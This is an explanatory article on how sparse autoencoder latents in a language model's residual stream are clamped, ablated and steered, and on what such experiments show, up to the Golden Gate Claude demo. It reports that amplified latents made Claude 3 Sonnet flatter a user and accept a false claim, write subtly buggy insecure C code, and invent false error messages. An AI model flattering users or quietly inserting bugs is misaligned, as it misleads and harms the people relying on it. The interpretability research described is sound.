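# Causal effects and steering power of sparse autoencoder latents in the residual stream

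## Latents in the residual stream, and what a causal claim about them requires

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from many thousands or millions. Each unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is called a latent. Many latents activate on text about something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or the Arabic script, and this has made SAEs a leading tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. A latent that activates on a topic may still not affect the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, a researcher has to raise the latent's activation, or set it to zero, while the model runs, and measure how much the output changes, if at all.

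Many papers call a latent a "feature". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines a feature as a concept that the model operates on, and a latent as a learned direction that may or may not encode a feature. The distinction is worth keeping because calling a latent a feature partly assumes that the model uses what the latent encodes, which is the causal claim being tested.

### The residual stream and its decomposition

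A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

The usual picture of what happens in between comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the layers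 so far have added. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last state of the stream into logits. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons, which write roughly the negative of what they read.

The individual coordinates of this vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So anyone looking for meaningful parts has to look for directions, and there are probably more of these than the stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by giving them almost perpendicular directions, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

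An SAE is a way of searching for those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. For a stream vector $x$, the encoder computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

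$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent contributes in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

averaged over a great many tokens. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, punishes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to match, and so escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. Other designs get sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a threshold that it learns for each latent.

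The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Researchers who splice an SAE into a running model often add this term back, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does, so that the stream is unchanged until someone changes a latent. The error can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million latents with fewer than 300 active on an average token, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be in the error, where changing a latent has no effect on it. If part of a concept is in the error, switching off the concept's latent will not fully remove the concept.

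Commercial models are closed to most researchers, so most open experiments use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia stores the texts that most strongly activate each latent in such collections. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), for example, uses latents from Gemma Scope and their activating texts from Neuronpedia.

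### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so another language model usually reads the passages. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had Claude write an explanation of each latent from examples of tokens that activated it. Claude then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the latent would be on new text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

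Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of a handful of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ratings ran from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fit the labels well, and weak ones fit less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent, later used in the public demonstration Golden Gate Claude, is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

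All of this concerns the input text. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations without using any information about what the rest of the model does with them, and an explanation drawn from activating passages contains nothing about effects either. Latents could in principle reflect patterns in the training text and have no bearing on the network's function. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents still responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". They could make little sense of the other latents, so the trained model clearly contributed structure of its own. But the single-token latents show that a latent can have a clear label even in a network that computes nothing useful.

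### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

A label supports the correlational claim that the latent is active when the concept is present. Sufficiency and necessity are stronger, causal claims. A latent is sufficient for a concept if amplifying the latent makes the concept appear in output that would otherwise lack it. A latent is necessary if removing it also removes the concept or the behaviour that depends on the concept. Neither property implies the other, because a sufficient latent may be unnecessary if the model has another route to the same answer, and a necessary latent may be insufficient if the model also needs a second signal. In practice, both properties are matters of degree and hold for some range of prompts and intervention strengths.

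Bricken and colleagues ran all of these tests on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which its activation was high. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a plain list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. Calling the latent "necessary" would still be too strong, because several other latents also respond to Arabic script and contribute to predicting it.

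Templeton and colleagues were just as careful about a latent that responded to misspelt variable names in three programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid function arguments, but not to misspellings in English prose. They noted that this pattern showed that the latent responded to bugs, but not that it affected anything, so they ran separate steering experiments to look for an effect.

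The correlation can also hold while sufficiency fails. Arad and colleagues describe a latent at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is strongly active on the word "primary". They amplified it while the model continued the prompt "She saw a". A small push did nothing visible. A medium one gave a sentence about a teacher, and a large one gave the word "school" over and over, with "primary" turning up only occasionally. The model continued as if the word "primary" had just occurred in the text. The latent does have a causal effect, then, but not the one that its label would lead a user to expect. (Arad and colleagues went on to devise scores that separate latents of this sort from those that do steer.)

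*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests necessity in a small experiment on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. It uses prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that occurs only once. Munigety trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 9 and found, for each of sixteen names, a latent that was highly active when that name was the answer and barely active when it was the distractor. The ten most selective latents were active on every reworded prompt in which their name was the answer, which makes them excellent latents by the usual standard for labelling.

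Removing one of these latents narrowed the gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's by 0.67 on average, from a starting gap of nearly 3.8, and only on prompts about its own name. With fifteen removed at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts. This is weaker evidence than the per-name figure, because each latent matters almost only for its own name, so most of the fifteen removals were irrelevant to any given prompt. The per-name figure suggests that each latent makes a real contribution, but one the model can do without. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, which is plausible because the fifteen latents together explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, against 99.7% for the whole SAE, so the rest of the activations could easily carry the same information.

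The gap between activity and effect widened when Munigety reworded the sentence as "it was Tom who handed a book to". The latents stayed nearly as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the name Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. These results come from one preprint, which used an SAE of 1,024 latents trained on 2,000 near-identical prompts. The effect sizes are not a guide to those in large models, but they do show that steady activity does not guarantee a steady effect.

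### Why depth matters

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and trained their SAE on the activations inside its MLP, not on the residual stream. Only the MLP's output weights, a normalisation step and the unembedding lay between a latent and the logits. They could therefore multiply a latent's direction through those matrices to see which tokens' logits it would raise or lower. For the Arabic latent, the tokens whose logits it would raise most were pieces of Arabic characters.

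In this setting, labels predicted effects fairly well. Given only an explanation based on activating text, a language model could tell the tokens that a latent promotes from random ones 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a latent's effect might be too small to matter, or the latent might be active only where other latents had already made its tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore did not rely on the weights alone, and also removed latents to check their effects.

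A deep model breaks this short route, and a little algebra on the residual stream shows where. Let $x_\ell$ be the stream after layer $\ell$ and $g_k$ whatever layer $k$ adds to it. If someone adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a decoder direction $d$ after layer $\ell$, the stream at the last layer $L$ changes by

$$\Delta x_L = \alpha d + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big[\, g_k(x_{k-1} + \Delta x_{k-1}) - g_k(x_{k-1}) \,\big]$$

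This leaves aside that attention also carries the change to later positions in the text. The term $\alpha d$ is the direct route, in which the added vector stays in the residual stream unchanged. The sum is everything that later layers do differently because of that vector. They may amplify the change, leave it alone, turn it into something else, or cancel it by writing its negative. In a one-layer model the sum is empty. For an SAE halfway through a large model, it covers half the network. Templeton and colleagues put their SAE there because they expected to find abstract concepts.

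Bricken and colleagues conceded in 2023 that for larger models they had no "watertight argument" even for the claim that a larger activation has a larger effect. Later measurements support this caution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts, at layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, and compared the changes in the logits. Although a latent's decoder direction was the same in every context, few latents shifted the logits in a consistent direction when removed.

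Researchers still want a cheap reading of what a direction in a deep model promotes, and the standard tool for that is the logit lens. It applies the model's last step to a vector from somewhere in the middle. For a latent, Arad and colleagues write it as

$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\mathrm{unembed}}^{\top}\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

where LN is the final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and $W_{\mathrm{unembed}}$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens (Arad and colleagues keep twenty) serve as a description of the latent. Nothing in the formula refers to the layers between the latent and the output. In the terms of the equation above, the logit lens reads $\alpha d$ and leaves out the sum. It also ranks tokens without saying how far their probabilities will move, because in a real forward pass the normalisation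 acts on the whole stream and not on one direction alone.

The logit lens can miss effects that pass through later layers, as the "primary" latent shows. Its top five tokens under the logit lens are all spellings of "primary", so the direct route favours the word itself, yet strongly amplifying the latent mostly produced "school". Most of the network comes after layer 8, so later layers could have turned "the current word is primary" into a guess about the next word.

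The readings can also fail outright. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this partly to drift, meaning that a model may represent the same thing differently at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for drift with a separately trained translation for each layer. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which, according to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), measures an activation's average causal effect on eventual outputs across many contexts. This measure takes the later layers into account, but an average can hide the kind of variation between contexts that Hoang and colleagues found.

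## How a latent is clamped, amplified or removed

The logit lens and similar methods predict what a latent would do. To test this directly, researchers change the latent's value partway through a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) and let the remaining layers compute from the altered residual stream. Papers make this change in several ways, so a steering factor of 5 in one paper can be a much stronger intervention than a factor of 5 in another.

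### One intervention, step by step

Templeton and colleagues describe the basic procedure in words, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it out as equations. At a chosen layer, and separately for each token position, the researcher does the following:

1. Take the stream vector $x$ that the earlier layers have produced.
2. Encode it, which gives an activation $a_j(x)$ for every latent $j$.
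3. Decode those activations into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and store the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
4. Overwrite the activation of one latent, $i$, with a chosen value $c$.
5. Decode the edited activations, add $e$ back, and run the remaining layers on the result.

The vector that goes on to the next layer is therefore

$$x' = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j(x)\, d_j + c\, d_i + e$$

The original $x$ is the same sum with $a_i(x)$ in place of $c$, so nearly everything cancels:

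$$x' = x + \big(c - a_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Clamping a latent thus moves the stream along that latent's decoder direction, far enough to bring the latent's contribution to $c$. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the decoder holds what the latent writes into the reconstruction, while the encoder only has to detect a signal, so its weights may also reflect other things. The move therefore uses the decoder direction and not the encoder's weights.

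The value $c$ may be negative, although the encoder never outputs a negative activation. The result is simply a negative multiple of $d_i$.

Rerunning the encoder on $x'$ would not necessarily give the clamped value $c$. An active latent's activation would move from $a_i$ to $a_i + (c - a_i)(w_i \cdot d_i)$, which equals $c$ only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Other latents' activations would also change if their encoder weights are not orthogonal to $d_i$. Even though the researcher edits only one latent, later layers may respond as if several concepts had changed.

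### Why the error goes back in

If the researcher doesn't add $e$ in step 5, the new vector is $x - e + (c - a_i(x))\, d_i$. This subtracts $e$ from $x$ even when $c$ equals the latent's present value. Any difference in the output then mixes the effect of changing the latent with the effect of a lossy reconstruction.

Discarding the SAE's reconstruction error removes something systematic from the residual stream at every token. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that putting SAE reconstructions into a model damages its predictions more than random perturbations do. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which recounts this finding, also reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length.

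Keeping the error term, however, makes a bad SAE hard to notice, because the model running normally is no longer evidence that the SAE is good. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an extreme example in a comment on work that treats the error as another component of the model. An SAE with no latents would put everything into the error, so the model would run perfectly, but nobody would have learned anything about it.

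### Four variants

Clamping to a fixed value, as above, adds $(c - a_i(x))\, d_i$ to the stream. Zero-ablation is clamping with $c = 0$:

$$x' = x - a_i(x)\, d_i$$

On a token where the latent is inactive, this changes nothing, so ablation can only test a latent on text that activates it.

Ablation can also leave part of the stream pointing along $d_i$, because the error and other latents may have components in that direction. Replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot d_i)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ has length one, removes the whole component along $d_i$ and so affects correlated latents as well. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) calls this projective steering and lists it as untried.

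A third variant skips the encoder and adds a constant multiple of the decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Anthropic's post on social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet describes its steering as addition, but for details it refers readers to the paper by Templeton and colleagues, which uses clamping. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) adds the latent's direction scaled by $\alpha$, a coefficient times the latent's peak activation in the paper's data. Addition also works for vectors that don't come from an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, adds the difference between a model's average activation on texts with a concept and on texts without it.

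Arad and colleagues add in the latent's own coordinates. They raise its activation by $s$ times $a_{\max}$, the largest activation of any latent on the current input, and then decode:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i(x) + s\, a_{\max}, \qquad x' = x - e + s\, a_{\max}\, d_i$$

The second equation follows from their formula as printed, which replaces $x$ with the decoded vector and has no error term. If their code does the same, then every comparison between their steered and unsteered models includes the effect of losing $e$.

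Clamping and adding coincide when $\alpha = c - a_i(x)$, which reduces to $\alpha = c$ for an inactive latent. Many steering demonstrations use prompts unrelated to the concept, so the latent is inactive on almost every token and the choice hardly matters at first. It matters on text about the concept, where clamping holds the latent at $c$ on every token. This erases the ordinary variation in its activation and lowers it wherever it was above $c$. Addition raises the activation by the same amount on every token and so keeps the variation. The two methods may also begin to differ as a steered model writes. Once the output mentions the concept, the latent becomes active on its own, and addition increases that activation further while clamping keeps it at $c$.

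### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Take a stream with three dimensions, an SAE with two latents and no decoder bias, and the activation $x = (3, 1, 2)$. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same two vectors as weights, with biases of $-1$ and $-0.2$. Encoding gives

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 1) = 2, \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6 + 1.6 - 0.2) = 2$$

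The reconstruction is $2d_1 + 2d_2 = (2, 1.2, 1.6)$, and the error is $e = (1, -0.2, 0.4)$.

If we now clamp the second latent to 5, decoding gives $2d_1 + 5d_2 = (2, 3, 4)$, and adding the error gives $x' = (3, 2.8, 4.4)$. The short formula gives the same result, $x + 3d_2$.

Suppose the vocabulary contains the tokens "bridge" and "road", whose columns in the unembedding matrix are $(0, 1, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0, -0.5)$. If we ignore later layers and the final normalisation, each token's logit is the dot product of the residual stream with that token's column. Both logits are 2 before the edit. After the edit, the logit for "bridge" is $2.8 + 2.2 = 5$ and the logit for "road" is $3 - 2.2 = 0.8$. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "bridge" would rise from 50% to about 98.5%.

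The other variants, applied to the same $x$, give different results:

| Intervention on latent 2 | New stream vector | "bridge" logit | "road" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(3, 1, 2)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Clamp to 5, error added back | $(3, 2.8, 4.4)$ | 5 | 0.8 |
| Add 1.5 times the largest activation, error dropped | $(2, 3, 4)$ | 5 | 0 |
| Add $5d_2$ | $(3, 4, 6)$ | 7 | 0 |
| Set to zero, error added back | $(3, -0.2, 0.4)$ | 0 | 2.8 |

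The clamp and Arad and colleagues' variant both bring the latent to 5, but "road" ends up 0.8 lower with the variant, entirely because it leaves out the reconstruction error. Clamping to 5 differs from adding $5d_2$ because the latent was already at 2. On another token with $x = (3, 0, 0)$, the latent would be off, so clamping to 5 would also add $5d_2$, and ablation would do nothing.

### Choices that make papers hard to compare

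The strength of an intervention is a number, and papers attach different units to it.

| Work | What a factor of 1 stands for | Factors used |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | The latent's highest activation in the SAE's training data | Typically −10 to 10 |
| Danilov and colleagues | The latent's highest activation in their own dataset | −2 and 2 for labelling latents |
| Arad and colleagues | The highest activation of any latent on the current input | 10 for scoring latents |
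| Jørgensen and Hansen | One unit of raw activation | 100 to 575, in steps of 25 |

There is no fixed conversion between these rows. A latent's maximum is a single extreme observation that can only grow as the dataset grows, and the same multiple of the maximum gives a usually weak latent a small push. The push can instead be scaled to the norm of the residual stream, so that $|\alpha|\,\lVert d_i \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ is the same for every latent. This equalises the disturbance to the model, but it can drive a usually weak latent much further beyond its ordinary range than a strong one. Either choice is defensible, but readers cannot convert a paper's raw strengths unless it also gives the latent's maximum or the typical norm of the stream.

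Researchers also differ in where they intervene. Templeton and colleagues clamp latents at every token position of every input, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, who include the token that marks the start of the text. Anthropic notes that steering the whole prompt changes how the model processes the user's question as well as how it answers, and suggests that steering only the response might give cleaner results.

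But steering only the response can miss an effect. Danilov and colleagues found latents that make a model break out of its assigned character and comment as an AI assistant. In multi-turn conversations, this happened only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message.

The depth of the steered layer matters for a similar reason. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-IT because only five blocks remained after it and steering there had little effect in early trials.

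The last choice is whether all latents share one strength. Jørgensen and Hansen choose a strength for each pair of a latent and a label. They generate 20 responses at every candidate strength, then repeatedly split the responses, using one part to pick the best strength and the rest to score it. They take Wu and colleagues to have applied one value to all latents. *AxBench* is less clear. It describes choosing the factor on half of each concept's ten instructions and scoring it on the other half, which could equally mean one value per concept. This is worth settling before comparing the two sets of scores, because a common strength will be too weak for some latents and too strong for others, lowering the average even if every latent could steer well.

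### What ablation and amplification each test

Ablation tests necessity, on text where the latent is already active. Amplification tests sufficiency, with the latent much more active than the text warrants.

Redundancy is the usual reason for a false negative under ablation. Suppose three latents each add 2 to the logit of some token, and the token needs a total of 3 from them to win. Removing any one leaves 4, the model writes the same text, and three separate ablations all report no effect. (Measuring the logit instead of the text would catch the drop, provided that later layers did not compensate for it.)

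Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because an SAE often splits one concept between several latents, and the model can also recover the same information from other tokens. A behaviour removed at one position can therefore come back from another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed behaviour that they already knew was connected with it. Amplification avoids this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

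Ablation is also expensive, since each latent needs its own forward pass. Researchers therefore often approximate it by attribution, which multiplies a latent's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i(x)\; \big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x L\big)$$

Here $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as a logit or the model's loss (its prediction error), and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient at the stream. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient, which gives the attributions of all latents at once. Templeton and colleagues compared attributions with the effects of actual ablations on two prompts. The correlation was about 0.81, compared with only 0.12 for activations. Two prompts is a small sample, but the gap is wide enough that picking the most active latents is a poor way to find the ones that matter.

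Amplification has the opposite weakness, because it can put the model in states that it never reaches by itself. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp latents outside the range seen in the training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a latent is normally active alongside related latents, and the experimenter raises only one of them. Probably no text produces a stream with one latent at several times its maximum and the related latents at zero. Anthropic says such states may be "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective. Clamping a latent to a hundred times its maximum typically makes the model produce nonsense. At lower values the output may be fluent and on topic, but it still shows how later layers treat an unusual input, which may differ from how they use the latent in ordinary text.

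Danilov and colleagues respond by interpreting only the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size. For each latent, they run 12 prompts at coefficients of −2 and 2. They generate three texts for each combination of prompt and coefficient, one by always choosing the most probable token and two by random sampling, which makes 72 texts. A language model then judges whether an effect recurs across them.

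Steering downwards by subtracting a multiple of $d_i$ differs from ablation because it pushes the stream below the point where the latent is off, even on tokens where the latent was already off.

Amplification can also be moderate. Jack Lindsey, writing in the same *Circuits Updates*, multiplied latents' activations by 0 or by 2 on text where they were active. Multiplying by 0 (ablation) changes the stream by $-a_i d_i$ and doubling changes it by $+a_i d_i$, so the two perturbations are the same size. Doubling is much milder than clamping to ten times the maximum, and it gives more information about the latent's role in normal operation. But it cannot make a concept appear where the latent was inactive.

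### Random directions as a control

Any large enough push changes what a model writes. To credit the effect to a particular latent, a researcher needs to know what a push of the same size in some other direction would have done. The simplest control replaces the latent's direction with a random vector $r$ of matched length,

$$\lVert r \rVert = \lvert c - a_i(x) \rvert \, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

and adds it at the same layer, on the same tokens and prompts. The part of the latent's effect that exceeds the effect of $r$ is the part that depends on direction.

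Lindsey used matched controls of this kind on a four-layer transformer with an SAE after the third layer, and compared how much each perturbation raised the model's loss. He also explained why a uniformly random direction is a weak baseline. A model's activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, and training has probably concentrated the SAE's directions in the high-variance dimensions, which are likely to be the ones that later layers use. A uniformly random vector is spread over all dimensions, including many that hardly affect the output, so a latent could have a larger effect merely because it lies in the high-variance dimensions. His preliminary results with matched controls still favoured the latents, which he called "high-leverage" means of influencing outputs.

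A fairer comparison takes its random directions from the same heavily used part of the space, and other latents can provide them. Danilov and colleagues do this in an experiment on role-play. They compute an axis in the residual stream from the model's average state when it answers as an assistant to its average state when it answers in character. Then they push the stream both ways along a latent's decoder direction, with a small coefficient of 0.25 or 0.5, and measure how far apart the two runs are on the axis at each later layer.

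Some of that separation is trivial, because a decoder direction that already points partly along the axis will carry the stream along it whatever the later layers do. To estimate this part, they repeat the procedure with 40 randomly chosen latents at the same strength. At each later layer they fit a straight line that predicts the separation from the cosine between the decoder direction and the axis. What they credit to the latent $f$ is the excess over the line:

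$$\text{excess}_f = \text{separation}_f - (\beta \cos_f + \beta_0)$$

They then divide the excess by the spread of the random latents around the line. Forty latents are enough to fit a two-parameter line, but few for estimating how often a random latent would show an excess as large as the one under study. Even so, this control is more relevant to a latent's label than a comparison with random vectors, which can show only that the model is sensitive to the direction. A larger effect than other latents have on a chosen axis suggests that the effect is related to the concept the axis measures.

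## Clamping demonstrations, from Golden Gate Claude to persona latents

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and compared each steered reply with the model's default reply to the same prompt. The results are the best-known evidence that a latent can change what a model does. The comparison had no random direction as a control, but this hardly matters for the most striking results, because a random vector is very unlikely to make a model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

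### Two tests of a label

The three SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. This left the largest SAE with about 12 million latents to label or test.

Templeton and colleagues wanted a label to pass two tests. Specificity means that the concept is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and the ratings by Claude 3 Opus addressed this. Influence on behaviour means that changing the latent's activation changes the output in a way that fits the label. The paper introduces both tests with four latents:

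- the Golden Gate Bridge
- brain sciences, which covers neuroscience, psychology and related philosophy
- popular tourist attractions
- transit infrastructure, which covers trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Claude normally responds to questions about its physical form by saying that it is an AI model and has none. With the latent amplified, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and said the bridge was its physical form, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper. Clamping the transit latent to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

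The labels were based only on text that activated the latents, yet they predicted the effects of steering on prompts where the latents were inactive. Templeton and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents.

### Effects that go beyond a topic

Both results could arise simply because the latents make words about bridges more likely. The code-error latent is harder to explain this way because it responds to bugs in several programming languages.

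The prompt was a Python session that correctly defined a function to add two numbers and then called it on 1 and 2. With the latent clamped to three times its maximum, the model continued with an error message instead of the result. According to the message, Python cannot add two integers, which is false, and the error was on line 3 of a file, although the code had been typed directly into the session. The latent apparently indicated only that something had gone wrong, and later layers made up the details of the error.

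Templeton and colleagues then misspelt a variable in the function, so that the correct continuation was an error message, and clamped the latent to minus five times its maximum. The model gave the answer that the function would have returned without the typo. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the variable spelt correctly. Suppressing the vocabulary of error messages could explain the first result, if the number was the next most likely continuation, but it would not obviously produce the repair. Templeton and colleagues warn that the repair depends on the details of the prompt.

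Clamping a latent for addition gives even clearer evidence that steering can change what the model computes. The latent is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model code that calls a multiplication function on 1 and 2, and asked for the output. By default, the model answered 2 and explained that the function returns the product. With the addition latent clamped to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum, although the prompt contained the multiplication sign. Merely promoting words about addition would not produce the number 3, which depends on both inputs.

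Some effects of clamping are easy to miss. With a latent for insecure code clamped to five times its maximum, the model wrote a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Without clamping, it wrote a nearly identical program without either bug.

A latent's label can also be a slightly misleading guide to what clamping it does. Templeton and colleagues describe one latent, which is active on discussions of gender disparities in professions, as awareness of gender bias, but clamping it made a reply more biased as well as more explicit about the bias. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model by default offered a mixture of "he" and "she". With the latent clamped to five times its maximum, the model wrote that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun, gave only feminine examples, and then explained that this reflects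 a stereotype.

The sycophantic-praise latent is active on compliments such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". In the test, a user claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses". The default reply corrected the user and traced the idiom back to at least the 1800s. With the latent clamped to five times its maximum activation, the reply accepted the claim and called the user an unmatched genius. The default reply shows that the model already had information about the idiom's history, so steering changed whether the model used it. Anthropic takes the latent's existence to mean only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

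### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours that same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. The only change was to the model's internal activations while it ran. Anthropic stressed that it had not fine-tuned the model or added a system prompt (a hidden instruction) telling it to pretend to be a bridge.

Most of Golden Gate Claude's replies mentioned the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The model still tried to do what the user asked, since ten dollars could plausibly cover a toll and the story has a lover and a beloved. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, noticed the same thing in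 examples from the paper he was summarizing, where the model tried to make the amplified concept fit the context.

Anthropic called the change "precise" and "surgical". It was narrow in that it amplified only one of the SAE's several latents for closely related things. The latents most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" include one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent alone was enough to make the bridge dominate the conversation.

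### What the demonstrations prove

The clamping demonstrations prove that some latents are sufficient to change behaviour in the way their labels suggest. Anthropic's conclusion that these latents causally shape the output is hard to dispute. But the demonstrations give almost no information about how many other latents would do the same.

The main reason is that the latents were not chosen at random. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the four introductory latents because they were straightforward to interpret, not as a representative sample. They found others by running prompts about a concept they cared about and looking at which latents responded. In some cases they ranked latents by their estimated effect on the output, which favours latents that will steer well. Mowshowitz warned of selection effects at the time, and asked how far the results were typical and how far they were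 a demo. Anthropic later described these steering experiments as qualitative. Given only a dozen successes among 12 million live latents, the share that steers well could be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all.

The strength of the interventions is another limit. The clamps described above range from three to ten times the latent's maximum activation, or minus five times for the misspelt variable, so they don't show whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent has much influence on an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

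*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post written shortly after the demo, argues that naming a latent after its strongest activations gives a false sense of security. By Anthropic's ratings, the typical text on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only very high activations, which the post estimates by eye from a graph to be under 10% of the total.

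Templeton and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. A commenter on the post agreed that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but said the small ones still matter. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its size instead of counting all activations equally.

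The objection doesn't undermine Golden Gate Claude, because clamping sets the latent at or above the top of its range, where the label fits. It matters much more when a latent is used as a detector. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its code-error latent becomes active, which would cause many false alarms. The objection also limits the causal claim. If a latent is usually at a tenth of its maximum, on text unrelated to its label, it may have another function at that level, which clamping it to ten times its maximum will not reveal. Clamping it to a tenth of its maximum would be a more relevant test, though the effect might be too small to see in the text.

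### The Eiffel Tower on a smaller model

Outsiders could not repeat the demo on Claude. One open attempt tried to make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct constantly bring up the Eiffel Tower. Layer 15 of 32 had one latent that clearly responded to the tower, with a maximum recorded activation of 4.77.

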